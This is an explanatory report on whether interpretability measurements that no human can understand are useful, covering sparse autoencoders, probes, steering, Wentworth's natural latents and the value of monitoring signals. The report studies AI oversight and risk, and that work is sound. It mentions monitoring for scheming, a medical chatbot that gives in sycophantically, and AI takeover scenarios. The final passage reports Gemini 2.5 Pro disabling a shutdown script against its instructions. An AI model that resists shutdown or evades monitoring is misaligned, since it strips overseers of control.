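# Are interpretability measurements that humans cannot understand of any use?

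## What interpretability tools measure, and what makes a measurement unreadable

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The field exists because nobody designs those inner workings. A language model begins with random values for its parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections in the network. A training algorithm then adjusts these values slightly, trillions of times, to make the model better at predicting the next word. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the engineers' role to gardening.

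Anyone who has the finished network can read every parameter and record every intermediate result while the model answers a prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. But, in the words of the same article, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Interpretability researchers therefore build tools that reduce the raw numbers to a few that might mean something. Some of the results have a clear meaning, but nobody can say what many of the others stand for, and people in the field disagree about whether such numbers are worth having.

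### From activations to single numbers

The list of numbers a network computes at one layer for an input is its activation at that layer. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries. Reading them one at a time mostly fails because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common guess is that the network packs more pieces of information into the list than there are entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the superposition hypothesis and stress that it is only a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) examined the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, and found its individual entries no easier to interpret than random directions.

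A direction is a fixed list of weights, one per entry, that turns an activation into a single number by a weighted sum. Take an activation with only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reading is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4.

The arithmetic behind a reading of 0.4 is easy to check, but nobody can tell from the number alone what it represents. It might be how formal the text is, how far back the last full stop is, or nothing that anyone would recognise. Finding out takes further evidence, such as which texts raise the reading and how altering it affects the model's output.

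A feature is a direction, or some other internal variable, that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. Researchers differ on whether a feature has to mean something. Barez and colleagues tie each feature to a concept, though they add that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature only as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) of the space of possible activations, and leaves its meaning to be determined by experiment. The advantage of this definition is that researchers can ask what a feature means without assuming that it means anything.

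Some tools, such as probes, start from a label. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict some property. Given the activations from a thousand film reviews, each marked positive or negative, it finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The researcher chooses the label for the probe's output, and it may not describe what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues mention probes for parts of speech that may instead detect how common a word is, since the two are correlated. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the network uses it.

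Other tools start with no labels at all. A 2022 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where interpretability researchers publish, set the aim of splitting activations into "independently understandable pieces", and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

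The d's are directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Training reduces the gap between the activation and its reconstruction, though never to zero, and keeps the number of non-zero strengths small. It does not reward features for being meaningful. A feature is given a meaning afterwards, if at all, when a person or, more often, a language model reads the passages on which the feature is most active and proposes a description.

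Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. An engineer adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, which changes its output. Adding three times the direction above to (2, −1, 0.5) gives (3.8, 1.4, 0.5), and the reading rises from 0.4 to 3.4. Barez and colleagues work through the case of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, an engineer gives the model pairs of statements, one standing by an assessment and one backing down, and records the activation at the end of each. The engineer then adds the average difference between the two activations as the model writes.

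### Four reasons why nobody can read a number

A number measured inside a network is unreadable if no human can say what it stands for. This definition covers several quite different situations.

Often a measurement is unreadable because nobody has worked out yet what it means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Its internal numbers already had that meaning before anyone understood them. Understanding can also come in stages. Barez and colleagues describe networks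 trained on the operations of mathematical groups. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second team called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

Understanding some measurements may require a concept that humans lack but could learn. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an AI which outperforms every human-made tool in a scientific field must represent something about the world that people do not yet know, and they suggest looking at protein folding. Joshi and colleagues expect that describing some structure will require new words, and they cite an experiment in which concepts drawn from a chess-playing network improved the play of grandmasters. In such cases, further analysis of the network is not enough, because the person reading the measurement also has to learn the new concept.

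A quantity may also be too large or too tangled for any human to hold in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the possibility that nobody will ever explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to take in. For example, a full account of the probability that such a model gives to one next word would include every component that pushed it up or down. Each step is simple arithmetic and requires no new idea, but the account could have billions of terms. Redundancy adds to the difficulty. Quanta Magazine describes models in which many separate clusters of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining parts take over when one is switched off, so the effect of any one number depends on the state of many more. Still, it is hard to be sure that a given quantity will always be too complex to understand, since the clock-arithmetic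 network also looked tangled until someone found a short description of it.

Finally, a number may be an artefact of the tool and represent nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots of apparent brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with all its parameters set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe told positive from negative better than chance. A standard statistical correction should remove correlations this weak, but it helps less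 when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the trained parameters of the Pythia language models with random ones and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature, and they tested whether the description could be used to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained networks. So a feature can have a readable label and reflect nothing that the network learned. The labels still described real patterns, since features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may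 simply pass on structure that the text already has.

Even when a feature is real, a claim about it can be an artefact of the method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn one shared list of features for two models. Crosscoders had seemed to find features that exist in the chat version of a model but not in the base version it came from. Many of these turned out to exist in both. Either the penalty that keeps the list sparse had shrunk the base model's copy to zero, or the crosscoder had represented the same thing in the base model through other features. A different sparsity rule removed most of the problem.

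It takes work to tell an artefact from a feature that no one has explained yet. SAEs produce some "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of all words, and researchers had suspected that these were a by-product of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no dense features came back. When they instead removed an equal number of ordinary features, the dense ones returned, so the density came from the model rather than from the SAE's training. They were then able to interpret many of the dense features. Some track how far into a sentence or paragraph a word is, some track how uncertain the model is about the next word, and some make the model more likely to predict words that begin with a given letter. More than half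 remained unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are only noisy mixtures of others.

Whether an unreadable number is useful may well depend on which of these situations it comes from. If nobody has worked it out yet, doing so may be worth the effort, so part of its value lies in what people could later learn from it. If it needs a new concept, its value depends on whether anyone can teach that concept. If it is too complicated for any person to understand, only a machine could use it, or a person willing to act on it without understanding it. If it is an artefact, it is worthless as evidence about what the network learned, but it may still have some use. The probe on the random BERT did predict sentiment a little, presumably because a random network still lets through information about the words it receives. Someone with a new unexplained number usually does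 not know which of these situations they are in.

### Unreadable numbers and unreadable tools

An unreadable measurement is easily confused with an unreadable tool, but either can occur without the other. The weighted sum that gave 0.4 is simple arithmetic, yet nobody can tell what the result means. A verbaliser, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, produces plain English by a process nobody can follow. The same is true of the automatic labels on SAE features. Heap and colleagues generated theirs with a 70-billion-parameter language model, so their evidence that the features were readable came from a network that is itself opaque.

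Probes can fall anywhere between the two. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, but researchers can also give a probe layers of its own. Barez and colleagues warn that this can make the probe more accurate but its results harder to interpret. If the larger probe finds a property that the simple one misses, the network may hold the property in some complicated form, or the probe may have worked it out from other things in the activation. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score reflects its own power rather than the contents of the network. Barez and colleagues also report that a sufficiently complicated mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm chosen in advance. An answer that people can read therefore needs as much checking as an unexplained number such as 0.4 when it comes from a probe they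 cannot read.

### What people want the numbers for

Sharkey and colleagues list the practical aims of interpretability as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying them, predicting what they will do, improving them, and extracting what they know. For this report's question, these aims reduce to predicting behaviour (which includes monitoring), changing behaviour, and understanding for its own sake. Another use, which Sharkey and colleagues do not list, is specifying a goal for an AI.

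Evidence that a measurement predicts a model's behavior does not show that the measurement can be used to control that behavior. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses some requests. If an activation correlates with refusal, it can help predict when the model will refuse. But only an intervention can show whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, and only for the conditions tested.

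To specify a goal, a developer would choose a quantity inside a network, such as one that seems to represent human welfare, and train an AI to increase it. Someone then has to vouch that this quantity matches what the developer wants. Understanding the mechanism also does not determine what goal to choose. Barez and colleagues write that understanding how a model refuses requests "does not indicate what the model should value".

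Understanding for its own sake is harder to define, partly because many researchers define understanding by its uses. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats explanations as models that enable prediction, manipulation and control. A biologist who studies a protein-folding network may instead want an idea about proteins that holds independently of the network.

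People who take up the question of unreadable numbers tend towards one of four views:

- Only quantities that match human concepts matter, because people cannot judge or ask for what they have no concept of.
- A reliable signal is useful whatever it means, so long as it goes on predicting or controlling what people care about.
- Machines can use explanations that no human can read, so an explanation may do its job without ever passing through a person's head.
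- People can translate unreadable quantities into familiar terms, or learn the concepts they are missing, so a number that is unreadable today need not stay that way.

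## The view that only quantities matching human concepts matter

The main case for this view comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He starts from what people value and then turns to neural networks.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn a person's preferences by showing pictures from possible worlds and asking the person to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that the news rarely covers. If the pictures leave it out, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If pictures from another world show mass graves and the person ranks it low, the AI may learn only that people dislike genocides that get reported.

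So the AI should aim at what is actually happening, regardless of the person's impression of it. Wentworth uses ghosts to show why this is harder than it sounds. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, but since ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that a model of the world includes to account for what people do observe. Even a tree is a latent variable in this sense, because the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree. In the standard mathematical picture, a rational agent has a model of the world and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In his view, the inputs to a person's utility function are the variables in that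 person's own model, including things that may not exist. They are not light intensities, because people care about their friends and not just about how their friends look. He also rules out the complete physical state of the universe, writing "I don't directly care about molecules," since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, corresponds to each of these variables in the world or in another agent's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Until someone solves it, an AI that tries to help a person must either rely on the person's model and repeat the person's mistakes, or rely on a better model that may have no variable for what the person cares about.

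Many researchers try to reduce a network to a simpler circuit that computes the same thing. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls this "conceptually easy" and not where most of the value lies for alignment. This explains why Wentworth places far more value on the harder task of matching things inside the network to things outside it that people also represent in their heads. Someone who reduced a medical chatbot to a much smaller program with identical answers still might not know which of the program's variables, if any, represented the patient's health.

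A system can behave well even if nothing inside it matches human concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt all its outputs, and behave optimally with what looks like noise in between. He nevertheless expects most minds to be more orderly. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of mind in the same physical world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, and that these are mostly the ones people use.

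### Natural latents and the loaded die

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that makes part of this hope precise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with quite different latent variables. The theorem addresses when Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains her variable, without knowing how his model works.

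Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 results and X₂ is the other 500. Alice explains the results by the bias of the die, meaning the probability of each face. Bob has trained a neural network until its predictions match hers, but he does not know how it works inside.

The bias satisfies a condition called mediation: for anyone who knows it, the two halves are independent. Someone who does not know the bias and sees a lot of sixes in the first half will expect a lot in the second. Someone who already knows that this die lands on six a quarter of the time learns nothing about the second half from the first. With Λ for the latent variable,

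P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias also approximately satisfies a condition called redundancy, which requires that either half of the rolls be enough to work out the bias. In 500 rolls this die gives about 125 sixes, give or take ten, so the rate of sixes in each half is typically within two percentage points of 25%. A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions.

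From these conditions Alice can infer something about Bob's network, even though it is a mess to look at:

- If some activations in the network mediate between the two halves, they must encode the bias. Whatever the halves have in common has to pass through a mediator, and the halves have the bias in common. The activations may encode other things as well.
- If someone could estimate certain activations from either half alone, the bias must determine them. They may hold less than the bias does, for example only how often the die shows a one or a two.
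- If the same activations pass both tests, they are equivalent to the bias, so that anyone who has one can compute the other.

Since two halves of a real series never agree perfectly, the theorem also has to work with approximations. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has on average at most twice 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the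 more common side, or about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with such a guarantee. Bob could use the raw list of the first 500 rolls as his latent variable. The list is useless as an explanation, but it mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from X₁. Bob could also use the list of the second 500 rolls. So if Alice wants a variable that Bob's model must contain whichever latent he chooses, each list has to determine that variable, which is the redundancy condition.

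### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that variables failing its conditions are private noise that everyone can ignore. The result of the 317th roll fails redundancy, since nobody can work it out from the second half of the rolls, but it is still a fact, and it matters a great deal to anyone who has bet on it. When a variable fails the conditions, the theorem only does not guarantee that another agent's model contains it. The model may still contain it, and someone has to check.

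A natural latent also doesn't have to be readable. Alice's variable and Bob's activations are equivalent in the information they carry, and an encrypted copy of the bias would meet that condition. A person with the key could recover the bias, but nobody else would recognise it. *The Plan* (2025), the yearly update on Wentworth's research programme, lists this among the unsolved problems. The mathematics constrains what information a good model has to carry, but it puts much weaker constraints on how the model represents that information and on what laws relate one high-level variable to another.

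The theorem's assumption that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions matters most for measurements that humans cannot understand. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observed that AIs can learn from variables that people cannot learn much from. The reply was that this is not a problem, because the theorem applies to any part of the world on which the two agents agree, whatever they think about the rest. That is correct, but the theorem does not cover the rest. If an AI can predict how proteins fold and no human can, the two do not agree and the theorem does not apply, yet people would most expect to find concepts they lack in such cases.

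A natural latent may not exist even where the agents agree. Wentworth also expects everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures, built from several natural latents. So the theorem is a reason to hope for translation in favourable cases, but we can't use it to determine which of a network's variables matter.

### A stricter argument, and where it fails

Someone impressed by the pointers problem might be tempted by a stronger conclusion, that unreadable quantities have no value at all. The argument would go like this:

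1. What people ultimately want depends only on variables in human models of the world.
2. An unreadable quantity matches none of those variables.
3. Therefore nothing that people ultimately want depends on an unreadable quantity.

This reconstruction goes well beyond what Wentworth writes. He claims that most, not all, of the value lies in translation, and he is writing about alignment. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) comes closer to the view. It argues that people could align an AI if they could read and edit its model of the world, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. But even if that would be enough for alignment, other measurements could still be worth having.

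The strict argument relies on an ambiguous phrase, "depends on", which can mean either that one thing is partly made of another or that one thing affects another. Miners in the Ore Mountains of central Europe died of lung disease for centuries before radioactivity was discovered. Much of it was cancer, and an important cause was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the rock. The miners had no concept of radiation dose, so it wasn't part of anything they wanted, but it affected how long they lived, which they cared about very much. If they had owned an instrument whose reading rose with the radon level, they would have had good reason to consult it even without knowing what it measured.

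If "depends on" means "is partly made of", the claim about what people want is plausible, but it implies only that nobody wants an unreadable quantity for its own sake, which hardly anyone would dispute. If it means "is affected by", the claim is false, as the example of the miners shows. The argument looks strong only if a reader accepts the premise in the first sense and then reads the conclusion in the second.

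Even the ingredient sense needs some care, because a friend consists of molecules whether or not anyone has a concept of molecules. Wentworth grants in *The Pointers Problem* that the things he values are in principle a function of the low-level state of the world. He also makes the causal point himself in the AXRP interview, where he says that people mostly do not care about a system that optimises only a tiny patch of the world, except for its effects on things far away.

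A defender could reply that hidden causes like radon should be rare. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" states that information stays relevant over a long distance only if the world conserves it almost perfectly along the way. In his standard example, a gas in a box, each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help to predict the gas. Any observer with limited instruments ends up with the same few variables. If most of the world is like this, few quantities should have far-reaching effects, and people should already know many of them.

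This reply is somewhat convincing for physics, but less so for neural networks. The details of the gas become useless for prediction because no observer can measure every molecule precisely enough, but an engineer can record every number in a neural network as exactly as the computer stores it. Some of that detail may not affect the output, but all of it can be measured. Even in physics, people missed radioactivity until the 1890s, although it is a simple, lawful phenomenon with large effects.

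Human models change, which also weakens the premise that an unreadable quantity matches no human variable. *The Pointers Problem* mentions that the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objects that a person is a learner with no fixed model, so their values must somehow apply to every theory they might come to believe. In her proposal, values refer to a coarse picture of the world that stays the same, and each more detailed theory comes with a map back to that picture. For example, a person who learns about radiation still wants to stay alive, but now has a new variable that bears on their survival.

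*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* relies on a similar idea. It predicts that when an AI works in a field people do not understand well, the AI's unfamiliar concepts will be ones that people would have reached themselves. On that view, many unreadable quantities match concepts that people have not developed yet.

Wentworth also argues that many measurements match no human concept because researchers choose the wrong units. In *The Plan* (2023), he says they pick a unit because it is easy to measure, such as a single neuron or a direction, and then treat it as the natural unit of meaning. When it responds to several unrelated things, they conclude that the network is hopelessly complex. He compares this to modeling a system with a decision tree, needing an absurdly large tree, and concluding that the system itself is complex. If he is right, choosing better units would eliminate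 some of today's unreadable measurements. That is a reason to replace those measurements, but it doesn't show that they contain no information now.

Quantities that match no human concept will often still carry information about one. Suppose that a reading is the sum of two numbers. The first is 1 if a patient has an infection and 0 if not. The second is 1 or 0 for reasons that nobody will ever understand. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. The sum corresponds to no human concept, but a reading of 2 means that the patient is infected, and a reading of 0 means that the patient is not. The doctor learns nothing about the infection only when the reading is 1, which happens half the time. Bob's activations could be like this too, since they may encode the bias of the die mixed with other things.

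Some internal quantities may stand for nothing outside the network. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* suggests a variable that counts the steps in an internal procedure, like a counter in a computer program. Anyone who tried to interpret it from the texts that raise or lower it would probably fail. It would also fail Wentworth's test of matching something in the environment. But if the procedure stops when the counter reaches ten, anyone who wants to predict the output has good reason to track it.

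### Why goals need readable concepts

A more limited version of the view withstands these objections. Under this version, people need concepts they understand when they choose a goal for an AI, but they don't need to understand every number used for prediction.

The clearest example is Wentworth's "Just Retarget the Search" proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that an advanced AI will contain a general search process, a mechanism that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. He also assumes that the AI will have an internal concept of something people would be willing to let it pursue, such as what its user intends. An engineer with good enough tools would find both and set the concept as the goal of the search.

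This cannot work with a quantity that nobody understands. To pick the target, someone has to know that it is the user's intention and not, for instance, the user's approval, which an AI could win by flattery. But the engineer does not need to understand most of the network's other variables, as long as they have correctly identified the target and the search.

A measure used as an AI's goal has to meet a higher standard than one used for prediction, because the AI will try to maximise it. *The Plan* recalls the story of the Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to weight, it made a few big, useless lumps. Number and weight are reasonable indicators of output in an ordinary factory. They fail once someone tries to maximise them, because the easiest way to get a very high score often doesn't achieve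 the real aim.

Wentworth stresses that approximation itself is not the problem. Suppose that a quantity stays within 3 points of what people want, on a 100-point scale, in every possible situation. An AI that maximises it will choose a situation at most 6 points worse than the best one, because the quantity can overrate the chosen situation by at most 3 points and underrate the best one by at most 3. But this guarantee requires the 3-point limit to hold in every possible situation, and no set of tests can cover them all.

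A quantity used as a goal only has to be accurate in every situation, and an unreadable one might be accurate by luck, but nobody could know that it was. Knowing what a quantity stands for gives people some reason to expect it to stay accurate in situations they have not tested, while a record of past correlations gives them much less. A readable label does not guarantee this knowledge, since language models have also produced plausible labels for features of random networks.

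A measurement used only for prediction has to meet a lower standard. A doctor who uses an unexplained blood marker to decide whom to examine is not trying to raise or lower it. The marker only has to keep working for the kind of patient the doctor sees. If it fails, the doctor will miss some cases, which may be serious, but no powerful system has been searching for the patients on whom it fails.

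Retargeting has problems even when the AI's concepts are readable. Wentworth does not think retargeting is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) raises the possibility that the AI has only very fuzzy concepts for what people care about.

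Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the systems people should worry about will contain a search process of the right kind. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that searching through plans takes a lot of computation, so most of the work will go into deciding which plans to consider, and swapping the goal may leave that part unchanged. Another commenter gives the example of a chess engine with shortcuts designed for winning. Most of those shortcuts would be useless if the engine were told to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answers that people can be retargeted in roughly the required sense. He lists the jobs one colleague has taken on over a couple of years, from settling a neighbour's complaints about a party to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

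Shah's other objection is that retargeting works only if the interpretability tools are very good, whereas other safety methods can use poor ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Even if the tools reveal only which neurons are active, one AI could point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. This example still involves a human concept, but it does not need a faithful translation of the network. It suggests that the strict standard applies to retargeting rather than to safety work in general.

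### If an AI's concepts cannot be translated at all

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, is so much more pessimistic than he is. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to think in concepts fundamentally alien to people, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks there is maybe a 10–20% chance that they will, which would make his own hypothesis wrong.

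Wentworth considers an extreme case in which nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the AI's terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. People could then not give the AI their values as a goal, or even give it reliable instructions, because nothing inside it would faithfully represent what their words mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would be following its own notion of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that notion and took fewer resources. Interpretability would offer at best "some weak correlative heuristics which won't generalize well". Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom is a reasonable estimate if this is the case we are in.

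In this scenario, the AI's alien concepts decide whether anyone survives, which strongly contradicts the claim that unreadable quantities are irrelevant. Wentworth objects that measurements of these concepts would be unreliable, but he does not say they would be worthless. Even a weak heuristic has some predictive value. Whether it must fail in new conditions is a factual question, and Wentworth gives no evidence for his answer.

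In a reply below the post, Yudkowsky gives a different account of which human concepts an AI would share. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because both people and AIs have to predict an environment that contains electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern action, and the largest in those whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. He thinks human values are largely of this last kind. A commenter on *The Plan* raises the same objection about love and humour, which may be natural concepts for people but much less so for an AI.

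If they are right, the concepts that people would most want to use in choosing goals are the ones least likely to have a clear counterpart in the network. This is a problem for the view, because it demands readable concepts most strongly for that choice. Against this, another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that an AI that predicts people well should need variables for what they value, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter adds that this gives little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble those variables.

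## The view that a reliable signal is useful whatever it means

Some people judge internal measurements by their reliability alone. They generalise from cases like that of the miners of the Ore Mountains, who would have been right to consult an instrument whose reading rose with the radon level, although none of them could have said what it measured. A theorem supports this view under certain conditions, but anyone checking whether those conditions hold soon has to ask what the signal means.

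### What a signal is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem about someone who has to choose between several actions and can first make an observation without giving anything up. Good showed that, by their own estimates, they can expect to do at least as well by observing first as by choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

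The proof is short. Let e stand for a possible result of the observation, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one action for all cases, and can expect at best

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e).

Someone who looks can pick the best action for each result, and can expect

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e).

Looking at a measurement before acting can't lower the expected value of a decision, because a person who has looked can still take the action they would have taken anyway. It raises the expected value if at least one possible result would change which action is best.

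The proof does not depend on what e stands for. The person needs to know how often each result occurs and how well each action turns out when it does. A reading that is usually high before a failure and low otherwise would qualify, whether it tracks the length of the prompt or something nobody has a name for. A signal that could never change a decision has no value for that decision, even if everyone understands the signal perfectly. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, as when someone glances at a flickering dial and is only fairly sure that it was high.

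The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, nevertheless calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that looking uses no resources and doesn't affect the things on which the outcome depends. The second assumption is the worrying one for neural networks. If developers train a model until an alarming reading stays low, they may change the reading without fixing the failures. So the theorem covers readings that people consult but don't use as a target.

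A small calculation shows how much an unexplained reading can be worth. Suppose an AI agent fails in 1% of its runs and each failure costs 100. A human review costs 2 and always catches the failure. With no signal, letting every run go ahead costs 1 per run on average and reviewing every run costs 2, so the best policy is to review none.

Then someone finds a reading that is high in 90% of failures and 5% of normal runs. Out of 10,000 runs, about 100 fail, so the reading is high in 90 failures and 495 normal runs. Only about 15% of these 585 runs are failures, but reviewing them all is worthwhile because a review costs 2 and a missed failure costs 100. The reviews cost 1,170 and the ten missed failures cost 1,000, for a total of 2,170, or about 0.22 per run, compared with 1 per run without reviews.

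A much less reliable reading would still be useful. A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 2%. Since 1% of all runs fail, a high reading justifies a review if high readings are slightly more than twice as common in failures as in normal runs.

### When the correlation breaks

Suppose conditions change so that the reading is high in 5% of failures and 5% of normal runs. It then carries no information about which runs fail. Someone who keeps following it reviews 500 runs and misses 95 of the 100 failures, for a total loss of 10,500, or 1.05 per run. They would have done better to ignore it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about what people expect given their own probabilities, because this person still expects to lose 0.22 per run.

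The damage in this example is only 0.05 per run, against a gain of 0.78 while the signal worked. The share of failures with a high reading could fall from 90% to just over 10% before following the signal did any harm. The damage is small because the signal didn't replace another safeguard. Suppose instead that 5% of runs fail. Without a signal, the best policy is to review every run, at a cost of 2 each. With a working signal, people can review only the runs with high readings, which lowers the average cost to about 0.69 per run. If the signal then stops working and nobody notices, the cost rises to 4.85, well over twice the cost of reviewing every run. Adding an unexplained signal is fairly safe where there was no protection before, but it can be dangerous if people drop another safeguard because of it.

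So the signal's usefulness depends largely on whether people can tell when the correlation will hold. One way to tell is to keep checking the signal against actual failures. If 1% of runs fail, 1,000 runs contain about ten failures. A working signal would have been high in about nine of them, and one that had stopped working would probably have been high in none or one, so the difference would be obvious. But this works only if people find out about the failures and can tolerate a few. If a single failure would be catastrophic, or if the model hides its failures, they need a reason in advance to think that the correlation will hold.

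Knowing what a signal responds to can provide such a reason, or show that there isn't one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes an SAE feature that distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in this dataset the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The score alone gives no particular reason to distrust the feature, but someone who knows about the punctuation can predict that it will fail if the texts are edited to end the same way.

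People also have to learn the correlation, which is difficult if failures are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Training on hundreds or thousands of negatives, instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks, averaged over the five best probes. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

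Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but with ten or twenty times as many the probes got worse, possibly because they began to pick up the style of the generated emails. These results are encouraging for monitoring rare failures. But as Tyagi and Heimersheim say, spam is an easy concept for a current language model, and new and complicated misbehaviour may not be.

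### Who holds the view, and what they concede

Hardly anyone argues that understanding is worthless. Those who come closest say that researchers should judge a method by what it achieves, and that the pursuit of understanding should also be justified by its results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to a "pragmatic" approach and given up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. Its researchers now start from a real goal, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers, and choose a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe, and develop something more elaborate only if these fail.

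In one case, the team investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied.

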